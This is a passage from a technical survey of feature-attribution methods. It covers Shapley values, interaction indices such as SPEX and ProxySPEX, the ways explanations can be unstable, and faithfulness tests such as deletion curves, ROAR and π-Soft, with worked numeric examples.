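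For that ranking, Leemann and colleagues give each token a single SLALOM score, $u\,e^{s}$. They present it as proportional to the slope of the output as the token fades out. Differentiating their formula instead gives $\alpha_i(u_i - F)$, which is generally proportional to $u\,e^{s}$ only when $F$ is zero. With this exact slope, a mildly positive word in a very positive review gets a negative score because it lowers the average.

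SLALOM can't represent every interaction either. Its output is a weighted average, so it always lies between the lowest and highest values of the tokens present. It can represent the either-or filter by giving both words a value of 1, but not the filter that needs both words, because each word alone gives 0 and two 0s can't average to 1. It can't represent "not bad" for the same reason, since the classifier rated the two words together as more positive than either alone. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM doesn't cover the meaning of phrases.

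### Dividing a total and predicting a removal

None of this makes Shapley values wrong. They divide a total among the inputs, which doesn't require the model to be additive, so one can object that the theorem refutes a claim that isn't part of SHAP.

Leemann and colleagues answer this by pointing to how people use the scores. If a token has a score of 0.5, people naturally expect the output to fall by 0.5 without it, which amounts to assuming an additive model. The word "additive" in SHAP's full name encourages this reading. For the two spam filters, this reading predicts an output of 0.5 after one word is removed, but the actual outputs are 1 and 0.

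The objection is correct, and it limits Shapley values to a narrower use than many readers give them. Someone who wants to know what happens without a particular word can remove that word and run the model.

*InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) reaches a similar limit for conditional removal with correlated inputs. It proves that SHAP can settle every hypothesis in a set of possible models only if none of those models contains interactions. As a practical check, Enouen and Liu suggest training a generalised additive model, which sums one learned curve per input, on the same data. If the additive model matches the original model's accuracy, they consider SHAP generally trustworthy for that dataset. The two models' accuracy differed greatly on a bird photo classification task.

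Passing this check isn't enough, though. Another of their theorems shows that an additive model can have interactions under conditional removal once the inputs are correlated. The model $f = x_1$ is additive and would pass the check, but when the inputs had a correlation of 0.9, SHAP gave 0.45 to the input the model never uses.

### Scores for pairs

Interaction indices give scores to sets of input units as well as single ones. For units $i$ and $j$, the Shapley interaction index is

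$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is what $i$ adds when $j$ is present, minus what it adds when $j$ is absent. For the either-or filter the index is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and for the filter that needs both words it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula, with the same alternating signs, for sets of any size.

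Whether two inputs interact can depend on the scale used to measure the output. Suppose a model describes a photograph of a dog and a ball, and each object independently raises the probability of its own word from 0.1 to 0.9. The probability of both words is 0.81 with both objects visible, 0.09 with only one and 0.01 with neither, so the interaction is 0.64 in probabilities but zero in log-probabilities.

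A negative interaction can also have more than one meaning. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) compares an "or" rule when both inputs are 1 with an "and" rule when one input is 0. If all four combinations of two binary inputs are equally likely, marginal removal gives an interaction of −0.25 in both cases. The inputs substitute for each other in the "or" case, whereas in the "and" case the 0 switches off the other input's effect, which Oh calls gating. The Shapley values differ between the cases. Under "or", each input gets 0.125, while under "and", the input that is 1 gets 0.125 and the input that is 0 gets −0.375. The two kinds of score together therefore give more information than either alone.

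Oh sorts inputs into six roles, including redundant, amplified and gated. On eight tabular datasets, the two inputs had different roles in 45% to 57% of pairs with nearly equal SHAP values. This share could be different for image patches or words.

The main obstacle to scoring interactions is the number of sets. An input of 100 units has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and more than 75 million sets of five. The Faith-Shap index fits the best polynomial up to a chosen order under Shapley's weights. Kim and Lee (2026), in *TT-FSI*, compute it exactly for 20 units in under ten seconds, but their algorithm takes as input the model's outputs on all of the roughly one million coalitions. Grouping tokens reduces the number of units but hides interactions within each group.

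### SPEX and ProxySPEX

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid listing every set by assuming that only a few interactions matter. Their method, the Spectral Explainer (SPEX), writes the value function as a sum of products:

$$v = \sum_{T \subseteq N} F(T) \prod_{i \in T} z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if unit $i$ is kept and −1 if it is removed. This is a Fourier transform for functions of yes-or-no inputs. The either-or filter becomes $\tfrac34 + \tfrac14 z_1 + \tfrac14 z_2 - \tfrac14 z_1 z_2$, and the filter that needs both words becomes $\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 z_1 + \tfrac14 z_2 + \tfrac14 z_1 z_2$.

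The terms for single words are identical, and the Shapley values ignore the pair term. With every unit removed, a product of two factors has the same value as with every unit kept, so it contributes nothing to the total that the scores divide. By symmetry, each word's share of it is zero. The same is true of every set with an even number of units. (The analysis of "not bad" gave each word half of the interaction because it broke the value function into different terms.)

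To find the large terms, SPEX chooses masks so that each measurement is a sum of many values of $F(T)$. Most of these values are close to zero, so a sum usually contains at most one large term. SPEX then changes the masks systematically, which flips the sign of that term in a pattern that depends on which units are in $T$. It decodes the pattern with an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy transmissions, then subtracts the term and repeats.

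Kang and colleagues used $R^2$ to measure how well the result predicts the model's output on 10,000 random masks per input. $R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average output, and negative for worse ones. They used DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, for the film reviews and Llama-3.2-3B for the two question-answering sets, DROP and HotpotQA. The Banzhaf value also gives one score per unit but weights all coalitions equally.

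| Data | Input units | SPEX | Banzhaf | LIME | SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.67 | −0.25 |
| Film reviews | 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −6.77 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP | 128–255 words | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| DROP | 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.43 | −5.29 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

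The SHAP column makes single scores look worse than they are. Shapley's weights aren't designed for predicting outputs under random masks, which remove about half of the input. For both spam filters, the exact Shapley values have an $R^2$ of 1/3, while the best additive fit reaches 2/3. Redundancy makes the Shapley values fit far worse. If any one of ten words is enough to set the output to 1, their $R^2$ is about −280, because nearly every random mask leaves the output at 1 while the scores predict about 0.5. Kang and colleagues note that Shapley values are only meant to add up to the total. Errors in estimating the scores may also contribute to the low numbers.

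The comparison with Banzhaf values better measures what interactions add, and it shows a gain of 0.04 to 0.25. Simpler methods did about as well as SPEX where the inputs were short enough to list all pairs. On HotpotQA questions with 32 to 63 sentences, a fit with all pairs scored 0.59 and SPEX scored 0.57.

In these tests SPEX needed 27,648 model calls for an input of 37 to 92 units, and 43,008 for one of about 1,000 to 2,000. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this about tenfold by also using a pattern found in a sample of film reviews and captioned images, where the subsets of a large interaction usually had large effects too. When one unit was dropped from an important interaction, the remaining set was also important more than 80% of the time.

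ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked inputs and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. Each of these small decision trees corrects the errors of the earlier ones. ProxySPEX then extracts the trees' Fourier terms and keeps the largest; about 200 are enough. For 100 units, the largest budget in the experiments is roughly 5,300 model calls. Its predictions were about 15% to 25% more faithful than those of a sparse additive fit, but this comparison doesn't measure improvement over SHAP. The trees do badly if a large interaction has no important subsets, and Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to read than single scores.

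The trees also have their own errors. ProxySHAP, from Thies and colleagues, computes the trees' interactions exactly and can add a correction that estimates what the trees missed. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had a lower error than ProxySPEX. The correction becomes noisy for large inputs, and Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 units.

### What the interactions describe

In one example from Kang and colleagues, a model described a photograph as a dog playing with a basketball. SHAP highlighted the dog and the ball. SPEX also found positive interactions between them, and negative ones between different parts of the dog, which suggests that those parts are redundant. The value function was a log-probability, so the positive interactions don't come merely from multiplying two words' probabilities.

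In another example, GPT-4o-mini gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time to a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the five people. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley", and SPEX found a negative interaction among those two occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the familiar puzzle. That is plausible, but the interaction only shows which words matter together, and other explanations would fit it too.

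On HotpotQA, SPEX recovered more of the sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer than other interaction indices did. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotations only list the marked parts and don't record how they combine. Agreement with the annotations therefore can't confirm that the model combined the sentences as SPEX reports.

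All of these scores still come from removing inputs. AIhub's *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026) describes this step as central to both SPEX and ProxySPEX. In the examples above, SPEX replaced words with a token for unknown words and blurred parts of the photograph. If the replacements themselves affect the output, that effect can show up as an interaction. Suppose two words have no effect on the output, but replacing both with placeholders lowers it by 1. The interaction is 0 − 0 − 0 + (−1) = −1, the same as for two words that can substitute for each other.

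Conditional removal avoids the placeholders, but dependence in the data then also produces interactions. For $f = x_1$ at (1, 1) with a correlation of 0.9, the interaction between the inputs is 1 − 1 − 0.9 + 0 = −0.9, although the model uses only one of them. With marginal removal, the interaction is zero.

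## Four ways an explanation can be unstable

An explanation is stable if it changes little when something that should not matter changes. People call SHAP explanations unstable in at least four different situations, and a remedy for one often doesn't help with the others.

| What changes | What stays fixed | Usual measure | Does more computation remove it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The sampled coalitions | Model, input, removal method | Variance of the scores over repeated runs | Yes, but close scores need very many samples |
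| The removal method | Model, input | Rank correlation or top-k overlap | No |
| The input, slightly | Model, removal method | Change in the scores relative to the change in the input | No |
| The trained model | Data, training procedure, removal method | How often two inputs swap ranks | Not for a single model |

Rank correlation compares two whole rankings, and Spearman's version is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring units that two explanations have in common. The two measures can disagree. If two explanations of 196 patches have the same top five in the same order and the other 191 in random order, the top-5 overlap is 1 but the rank correlation is about 0.07. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the scores. For the model that outputs $x_1$ and ignores a correlated $x_2$, marginal removal gave (1, 0) and conditional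 removal gave (0.55, 0.45). The rank correlation between them is 1, although conditional removal moved nearly half of the credit to $x_2$.

Any measured change also needs a comparison with ordinary variation between runs. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tests how explanations of tabular data change when coarse ranges replace exact numbers. With three ranges, SHAP's scores typically moved by about 5% of the total credit, enough to reorder the middle of the ranking, while the top features stayed the same. LIME's scores also moved, but with five or more ranges they moved no more than they did when LIME was rerun.

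### Too few coalitions

An image with 196 patches has about $10^{59}$ coalitions, so a KernelSHAP run with 100,000 samples evaluates roughly one in $10^{54}$ of them. A 500-token prompt has about $10^{150}$ coalitions.

The unseen share matters less than it might seem from these numbers, because a Shapley value is an average. As in an opinion poll, the error of the estimate depends on the number of samples and how much they vary, not on the size of the population. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. However, many patches have scores that differ by less than this error.

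Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, estimate how many samples each of two units needs before one can tell which has the higher score:

$$n' = \left(\frac{z}{\phi_i - \phi_j}\right)^2 (\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2).$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of unit $i$'s contribution across sampled coalitions, and $z$ is 1.96 for an error rate of 5%. Suppose two patches have scores of 0.05 and 0.04, and both standard deviations are 0.2. Separating the scores takes about 3,070 samples per patch. Every sample compares the output with and without the patch, so the pair needs about 12,300 model evaluations. With scores of 0.041 and 0.040, the pair would need a hundred times as many. Perfectly interchangeable patches have equal scores, so no number of samples can separate them.

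Goldwasser and Hooker also developed tests that guarantee part of a ranking. One test, applied to a finished explanation, checks whether the highest score really exceeds the rest, then moves down the ranking and stops at the first rank that fails. The ranks that pass are all correct with probability at least $1-\alpha$, where the user chooses $\alpha$.

Sampling until this test succeeds makes a wrong ranking more likely to pass, because each repetition gives it another chance. SPRT-SHAP therefore uses a stricter test that remains valid whenever sampling stops. StableSHAP instead discards the samples for two features it cannot separate and draws new ones, using the formula above to decide how many.

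The guarantees assume that the estimated scores are independent, unbiased and normally distributed, with known variances. KernelSHAP uses the same coalitions for every feature, so its scores aren't fully independent, but the error rates still stayed within $\alpha$ in experiments on five tabular datasets with 12 to 30 features. On a credit dataset with 20 features and $\alpha = 0.05$, the test couldn't confirm even the top-ranked feature for more than a quarter of the inputs. It would probably fail to confirm a full ranking of 196 patches at ordinary sample sizes.

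With language models, each sampled coalition requires another compute-intensive model run, and if the model samples its answers, the coalition's value is also random. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) avoids sampling coalitions when dividing credit for an answer among retrieved documents. A language model rates how well each document supports each key point in the answer. For each point, the value of a set of documents is the highest rating in the set. If three documents have ratings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0, the first two share 0.6 equally and the first gets the remaining 0.3, so the scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.

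This calculation is exact, and on one set of questions it used 5.4% of the tokens that a full Shapley calculation needed. KernelSHAP needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar agreement with human labels. However, the value function now measures how well the documents support the answer, not what the answering model would write without them.

### A different removal method

With more samples, the scores from each removal method converge, but different methods converge on different values. This happened with LIME's eight fill colours on ResNet-50, where the top patches overlapped barely more than random sets would. Sarpong and Commey cite a larger comparison by Krishna and colleagues, who applied six attribution methods to four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Those methods differ in more than how they remove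 inputs, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of removal.

Marginal and conditional removal measure different things, so it is odd to call a difference between their results instability. But people use both black and grey patches to represent missing information, so if the two colours produce different rankings, at least one is a poor substitute. Running an explanation with three fill colours takes only three times as much compute and shows which patches' ranks depend on the colour. Agreement across the colours doesn't guarantee that a patch's rank is right, since all three may bias the model in the same way.

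Averaging the scores over several colours is still a choice of removal method, because by linearity the averaged scores are the Shapley values of the averaged value function.

### A slightly different input

Two almost identical photographs should presumably get almost identical explanations. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove a limit on how much the scores can change when the input changes. They assume that the model is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that moving the input by a distance $t$ changes the output by at most $Lt$ for some fixed constant $L$. Their main results also assume that the scores are computed exactly, without sampling noise.

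With a fixed baseline or marginal removal, the kept units move no further than the whole input does, so no coalition's value changes by more than $Lt$. A Shapley value is an average of differences between two coalition values, so it changes by at most $2Lt$. For $d$ units, the distance between the two lists of scores is therefore at most

$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\| \le 2\sqrt{d}\,L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

The same limit holds for leave-one-out.

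Conditional removal adds another source of change, because slightly different visible units can imply different values for the missing ones. The constant $L$ becomes $L + 2BM$, where $B$ is a limit on the size of the output and $M$ is a limit on how quickly the conditional distribution changes. This also assumes that such an $M$ exists. For independent inputs, $M$ is zero. For two standard normal inputs, the formula from Lin and colleagues gives an $M$ of about 1.5 at a correlation of 0.9 and 5.0 at 0.99. If $L$ and $B$ are both 1, the limit for conditional removal is about 4 times the limit for marginal removal in the first case and 11 times in the second.

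These worst-case limits are loose, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they are often too conservative. With 196 patches, $2\sqrt{d}$ is already 28, and $L$ is hard to compute for a realistic network. On wine data and handwritten digits, they found that SHAP scores changed less under small input changes when they trained networks with more weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Weight decay makes the model itself less sensitive, which extra computation on the explanation can't do. The theory is less informative about text, where changing a word replaces one vector with another, and there may be no small change in between.

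Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, use "stability" for a different property. They keep only the highest-scoring quarter of the units and test whether the prediction stays the same when they restore a few more. For one photograph, a vision transformer predicted "loggerhead sea turtle" from the patches LIME selected, but "coral reef" when three more patches were added.

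Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, had earlier obtained guarantees by averaging a classifier's predictions over randomly masked copies of the input. Those guarantees apply to the averaged classifier, which becomes less accurate as the masking gets heavier. Jin and colleagues leave the classifier alone and estimate the share of additions, up to a chosen number of units, that preserve the prediction. They draw $N$ additions at random and count. The estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true share with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ if

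$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 738 additions, the error is at most five percentage points with 95% confidence, however many patches the image has. Estimating a single proportion is much easier than ranking 196 scores. The guarantee requires independent, uniform draws but no assumptions about the model.

On photographs, selections made by LIME and SHAP preserved the prediction more often than random selections or those made by gradient-based methods. The methods were hard to tell apart on tweets classified by RoBERTa.

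A high rate doesn't show that the scores are stable, or even that the selected units explain the original prediction. The definition compares the selected patches with slightly larger selections, not with the full image, so a network that labelled every mostly black image "crossword puzzle" would get a perfect rate.

### A retrained model

Training usually involves random choices, so two runs on the same data can produce equally accurate models that rely on different inputs. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study what this does to global rankings, which order the features of a dataset by their average importance over many inputs. They define three properties:

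- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever that model gives the first more importance.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every retrained model.
- It is complete if it orders every pair of features. (This has nothing to do with completeness as another name for efficiency.)

No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two equally good models order some pair of features in opposite ways. Suppose model $f$ gives more importance to feature $j$ than to $k$, and model $f'$ does the reverse. A complete ranking must put one of the two features above the other, and a stable ranking must use the same order for both models. Either order is unfaithful to one of the models.

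Such pairs of models are easy to construct when two features $j$ and $k$ are interchangeable in the data. If a model relies more on $j$, swapping the two inputs before they reach it gives an equally accurate model that relies more on $k$. The difference between the two models can be large when the features are strongly correlated, because a model can then use almost only one of them and lose little accuracy.

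Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public tabular datasets. They called a dataset unstable if more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher in at least one pair with an absolute correlation above 0.5. By this definition, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. Some of this increase would occur even if individual pairs were equally stable, because datasets with more features contain more pairs and one unstable pair is enough to count.

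How often two correlated features swap ranks also depends on how much they differ in importance. In a dataset of breast-tumour measurements, two features with a correlation of 0.98 swapped ranks in 48% of comparisons, while another pair with a correlation of 0.82 did so in only 2%, because one feature was clearly more important. That experiment also split the data into training and test sets differently for each model. When all models used the same split, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37% to 23%.

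Their method, DASH, averages importance over many retrained models. Interchangeable features then approach a tie, which gives up completeness for stability. On artificial data, averaging 25 models reduced the swap rate from 16–19% to 3–4%. The tumour pair was harder to stabilise, with swaps in 45% of comparisons for single models and 30% for averages of 25. The rate was zero for averages of 50, but there were only 50 models in total, so each average probably used the same models. Their formula suggests that this pair needs averages of about 120 models.

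Lin and colleagues also show that if the outputs of two models never differ by more than $D$, their lists of Shapley values are at most $2\sqrt{d}\,D$ apart. For marginal removal, $D$ has to cover impossible inputs as well as realistic ones, while for conditional removal only realistic inputs count. This is why the models $f$ and $g$ from the earlier example had identical conditional scores and very different marginal ones. Two models that nearly agree on all realistic inputs must therefore have similar conditional scores, though a tiny change can still reverse the order of two nearly equal scores. Caraker and colleagues argue that conditional SHAP remains unstable when features have equal effects, but acknowledge that the software setting in their experiment doesn't exactly compute conditional scores.

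### From tables to transformers

Caraker and colleagues also trained 20 small neural networks on the tumour measurements. With KernelSHAP, 87% of feature pairs were unstable. To check whether sampling noise caused this, they explained one fixed network 20 times with different background examples, which supply the values for removed features. Only 11% of pairs were unstable with 50 background examples and 4% with 200, so most of the instability came from differences between the networks.

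Their test on a language model is much weaker evidence. They used DistilBERT and ranked tokens by the attention they received, not by SHAP. When they added random noise to the attention weights of ten copies, 88% of neighbouring token pairs were unstable. When they instead fine-tuned five copies on film reviews, 14.5% were unstable. The noise was roughly twenty times larger than the changes from fine-tuning, so the lower figure is the better guide to the effect of retraining. Even that figure comes from only five models, so one model that ranks a pair differently is enough to exceed the 10% threshold. They call the result preliminary and don't claim that their theorem covers it.

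Results about global rankings also may not apply to explanations of single inputs. Caraker and colleagues argue that single explanations are, on average, at least as unstable as global rankings, but this assumes that averaging over inputs leaves the gap between two features unchanged. Suppose one feature scores 1 and the other 0 on half of the inputs, and the reverse on the other half, with random changes of at most 0.01 between models. The global averages are nearly tied, so their order can change between models, but the order for any single input stays the same. Single explanations can still be unstable. In Caraker and colleagues' simulated loan data, 43% of rejected applicants got a different main reason depending on which of 25 models was used.

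For images, a global ranking of patch positions makes little sense, because the same position may show a dog in one photograph and sky in the next. The short proof still applies to a single photograph if two equally good models rank two of its patches in opposite orders. We can't infer from the tabular results how often equally good vision transformers disagree in this way.

An explanation of which patches a deployed model uses can be correct even if another training run would have produced a model that uses others. Averaging over retrained models could even hide what the deployed one does. Differences between training runs matter when someone uses the explanation to draw conclusions about the data, or expects it to remain valid after the model is updated. Explanations of a fixed model can also vary if the explanation method itself involves training. ViT Shapley trains a surrogate and an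 explainer, so a second training run could give different scores for the same classifier. Repeating the training would measure this variation, but each repetition takes many hours.

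## Faithfulness tests that remove the inputs again

Even a perfectly stable explanation can describe the model wrongly. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model does. Nobody knows the correct scores for a large network, so researchers usually test faithfulness indirectly, by removing the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and checking whether the output falls.

### The standard tests

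The deletion test removes units from most to least important and records the output after each step. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) writes the result as an area:

$$\text{Deletion} = \int_0^1 p(c \mid x_\theta)\, d\theta,$$

where $x_\theta$ is the image without the top-ranked fraction $\theta$ of its content and $c$ is the predicted class. A good ranking makes the probability drop early, so a lower area is better. Insertion starts with everything removed and restores the units in the same order. There, a higher area is better.

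Suppose a photograph has three patches: a dog's head, its body and the sky. The classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9. Painting the head grey lowers this by 0.6, painting the body grey lowers it by 0.2, and painting the sky grey changes nothing, whatever else is missing. Because the effects simply add up, these numbers are also the Shapley values. Removing the patches in that order gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. If straight lines join these points, the area is

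$$\tfrac13\left(\tfrac{0.9}{2} + 0.3 + 0.1 + \tfrac{0.1}{2}\right) = 0.3.$$

The worst order (sky, body, head) gives 0.7. Insertion in the best order passes through 0.1, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9, for an area of 0.7.

In an additive case like this one, the two areas add up to the same total for every ranking, here 1, so the same ranking is best on both tests. With redundant patches, the tests can conflict. Suppose either of two dog patches is enough to raise the output by 0.6, a ball raises it by 0.1, and the output with nothing visible is 0.2. The deletion score is best when both dog patches are removed before the ball, because the output stays high until both are gone. The insertion score is best when one dog patch is added first and the ball second, because the other dog patch adds nothing. No ranking is therefore best on both tests. This may partly explain the contradictory insertion and deletion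 results that *EvalAttAI* (2023) mentions.

For text, researchers more often use comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) defines as averages over many inputs of

$$\text{Comp} = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x \setminus e), \qquad \text{Suff} = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid e).$$

Here $e$ is the set of top-ranked units, $x \setminus e$ is the input without them, and $\hat y$ is the model's original prediction. Comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency low. If $e$ is the dog's head, comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. Sufficiency is negative if the model is more confident with only the top-ranked units than with the full input. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) computes both measures for the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens, ranked by LIME and KernelSHAP.

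ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", adds a training step. It removes the top-ranked share $t$ of every input in the dataset $D$, which gives a reduced dataset $D_t$, and trains a new model $f_t$ on it:

$$\text{ROAR}(t) = \text{accuracy}(f, D) - \text{accuracy}(f_t, D_t).$$

A large drop means that the removed units carried information that the rest of the input could not replace.

### Why the tests can be circular

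Now suppose we paint the same three patches black instead of grey. A black square in a bright sky is so unusual that it lowers the probability of "dog" by 0.5. Blacking out the head lowers it by only 0.2, and the body by 0.1. The Shapley values computed with black patches therefore rank the sky first. The table shows the deletion areas for both rankings.

| Ranking | Tested with grey patches | Tested with black patches |
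| --- | --- | --- |
| From grey removal: head, body, sky | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| From black removal: sky, head, body | 0.57 | 0.37 |

Each ranking scores best on the test that covers parts of the image with the same colour used to compute the ranking. The explanation computed with black squares assigns importance to the sky because of an artefact, and the test with black squares supports that result because it produces the same artefact. The agreement shows that the ranking correctly predicts how black squares affect this classifier, but it is much weaker evidence of why the classifier recognised the dog in the intact photograph.

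A method can also optimise directly for the test used to evaluate it. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises a ranking for the areas under the insertion and deletion curves, then evaluates it by the insertion area minus the deletion area. This is a reasonable way to find a ranking that does well on both curves, but a high score then partly measures how well the optimisation worked.

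However, a method that perturbs inputs in much the same way as the test can still score poorly on it. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested token rankings by masking attention to the chosen tokens. AtMan, one of the methods compared, also manipulates attention to measure each token's effect, yet it did far worse than two methods that remove nothing. AtMan perturbs tokens one at a time, while the test masks up to a fifth of them together. It may therefore have missed tokens that can substitute for each other, as leave-one-out does.

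### Ways out of the circle

ROAR avoids testing a model on gaps that were absent from its training data, but the retrained model, like ViT Shapley's surrogate, may use different inputs from the original. If it learns to recognise dogs by their paws once the heads are removed, accuracy hardly falls, even if the original classifier relied mainly on heads and the ranking correctly put them first. The positions of the gaps can also reveal the class, as Covert and colleagues suspected in their own retraining test. The test also takes a lot of compute, since comparing five methods at five removal rates requires 25 training runs.

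*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* keeps the original model and multiplies the probability at each step by a score for how normal the image looks, so strange images count for less. But if a lower area under the resulting curve still counts as better, a ranking can score better simply because the image looks strange sooner.

One can repeat the test with several kinds of removal. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* reports results for both deleted and masked words, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* uses two kinds of perturbation. Shilpika and colleagues recommend comparing methods only under identical perturbations. This makes the comparison consistent, but it may still favour the method whose own way of removing inputs is most similar to the test's. If a ranking wins under grey, black and blurred patches, an artefact of one colour can't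 explain the win, though an artefact common to all three could. If the results disagree, as in the table above, the test doesn't show which to believe.

Random rankings are necessary as a control, but they are a weak one. Top-ranked patches usually cluster on the object, while random patches are scattered over the whole image, so removing one set or the other also differs in how unnatural it makes the image. A better control would match the number, size and arrangement of the removed patches.

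### Soft masks and the number of words kept

Another reply is to let the scores set the probability of removal. Two tests from 2023, Soft-NS (for sufficiency) and Soft-NC (for comprehensiveness), do this for text. They require every token's score $s_i$ to lie between 0 and 1. Soft-NS keeps each token with probability $s_i$ and otherwise sets its vector to zero. Soft-NC does the reverse and removes each token with probability $s_i$. The tests then compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after, using the Hellinger distance:

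$$H(P, Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_j \left(\sqrt{p_j} - \sqrt{q_j}\right)^2}.$$

This is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If $H_0$ is the distance when all the vectors are zero, the two results are

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\, H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}.$$

Higher values are better on both Soft-NS and Soft-NC. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that these tests favour methods with larger average attribution scores. Suppose one method gives two tokens scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.2. Both methods rank the tokens the same way, but Soft-NS keeps an average of 1.2 tokens for the first method and 0.6 for the second. Soft-NC likewise removes twice as many tokens for the first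 method. Keeping more text usually changes the output less, and removing more text usually changes it more, so the first method tends to score higher on both tests.

On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 words on average and got a Soft-NS of 0.132. Only one method did better, getting 0.138 with 62 words. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to the input along a path from a baseline, kept 18 words and got 0.089. The evidence for Soft-NC is less clear, because random scores got only 0.005 on it, about the same as most other methods, despite keeping so many words.

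Huang and Chan's correction, π-Soft, raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average becomes a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac1m \sum_{i=1}^m s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

Every method then keeps the same expected share of the $m$ tokens, and the order of the scores doesn't change. The test repeats this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and averages 15 random draws at each. The final measure is the area under the resulting curve.

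The correction gives every set of scores the same average but not the same distribution. With a target of 0.6, scores of 0.8 and 0.4 stay as they are, while 0.4 and 0.2 become about 0.69 and 0.51. Halving every score can therefore still change the result. This would matter for SHAP because its scores can be negative, so someone would first have to choose how to convert them to numbers between 0 and 1.

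The name "soft" is also slightly misleading, because each draw either keeps a token's vector intact or sets all of it to zero. The model therefore still receives inputs with whole tokens blanked out, which Huang and Chan acknowledge can differ from natural text. Hase and colleagues also found zero vectors to be among the worse removal methods they compared.

Huang and Chan run the test in two ways. With dynamic routing, the model recomputes its attention weights on the altered text, so removing one token can shift attention to others. With fixed routing, it reuses the weights from the original text. For example, three tokens with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 keep those weights even if the first token's vector is now zero. Fixed routing mainly isolates the content each token contributed, while dynamic routing also includes the change in attention caused by the removal.

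Grad-ELLM, which combines attention with gradients (the sensitivity of the output to small changes), was compared with seven existing methods and random scores. None of these methods is a SHAP variant. The table gives areas under dynamic routing for some of the methods, averaged over three classification and two text-generation datasets. Value Zeroing measures the effect of zeroing a token's representation inside the model.

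| Method | Llama, π-Soft-NS | Llama, π-Soft-NC | Mistral, π-Soft-NS | Mistral, π-Soft-NC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.460 | 0.517 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.463 | 0.516 |
| Attention | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Random | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |

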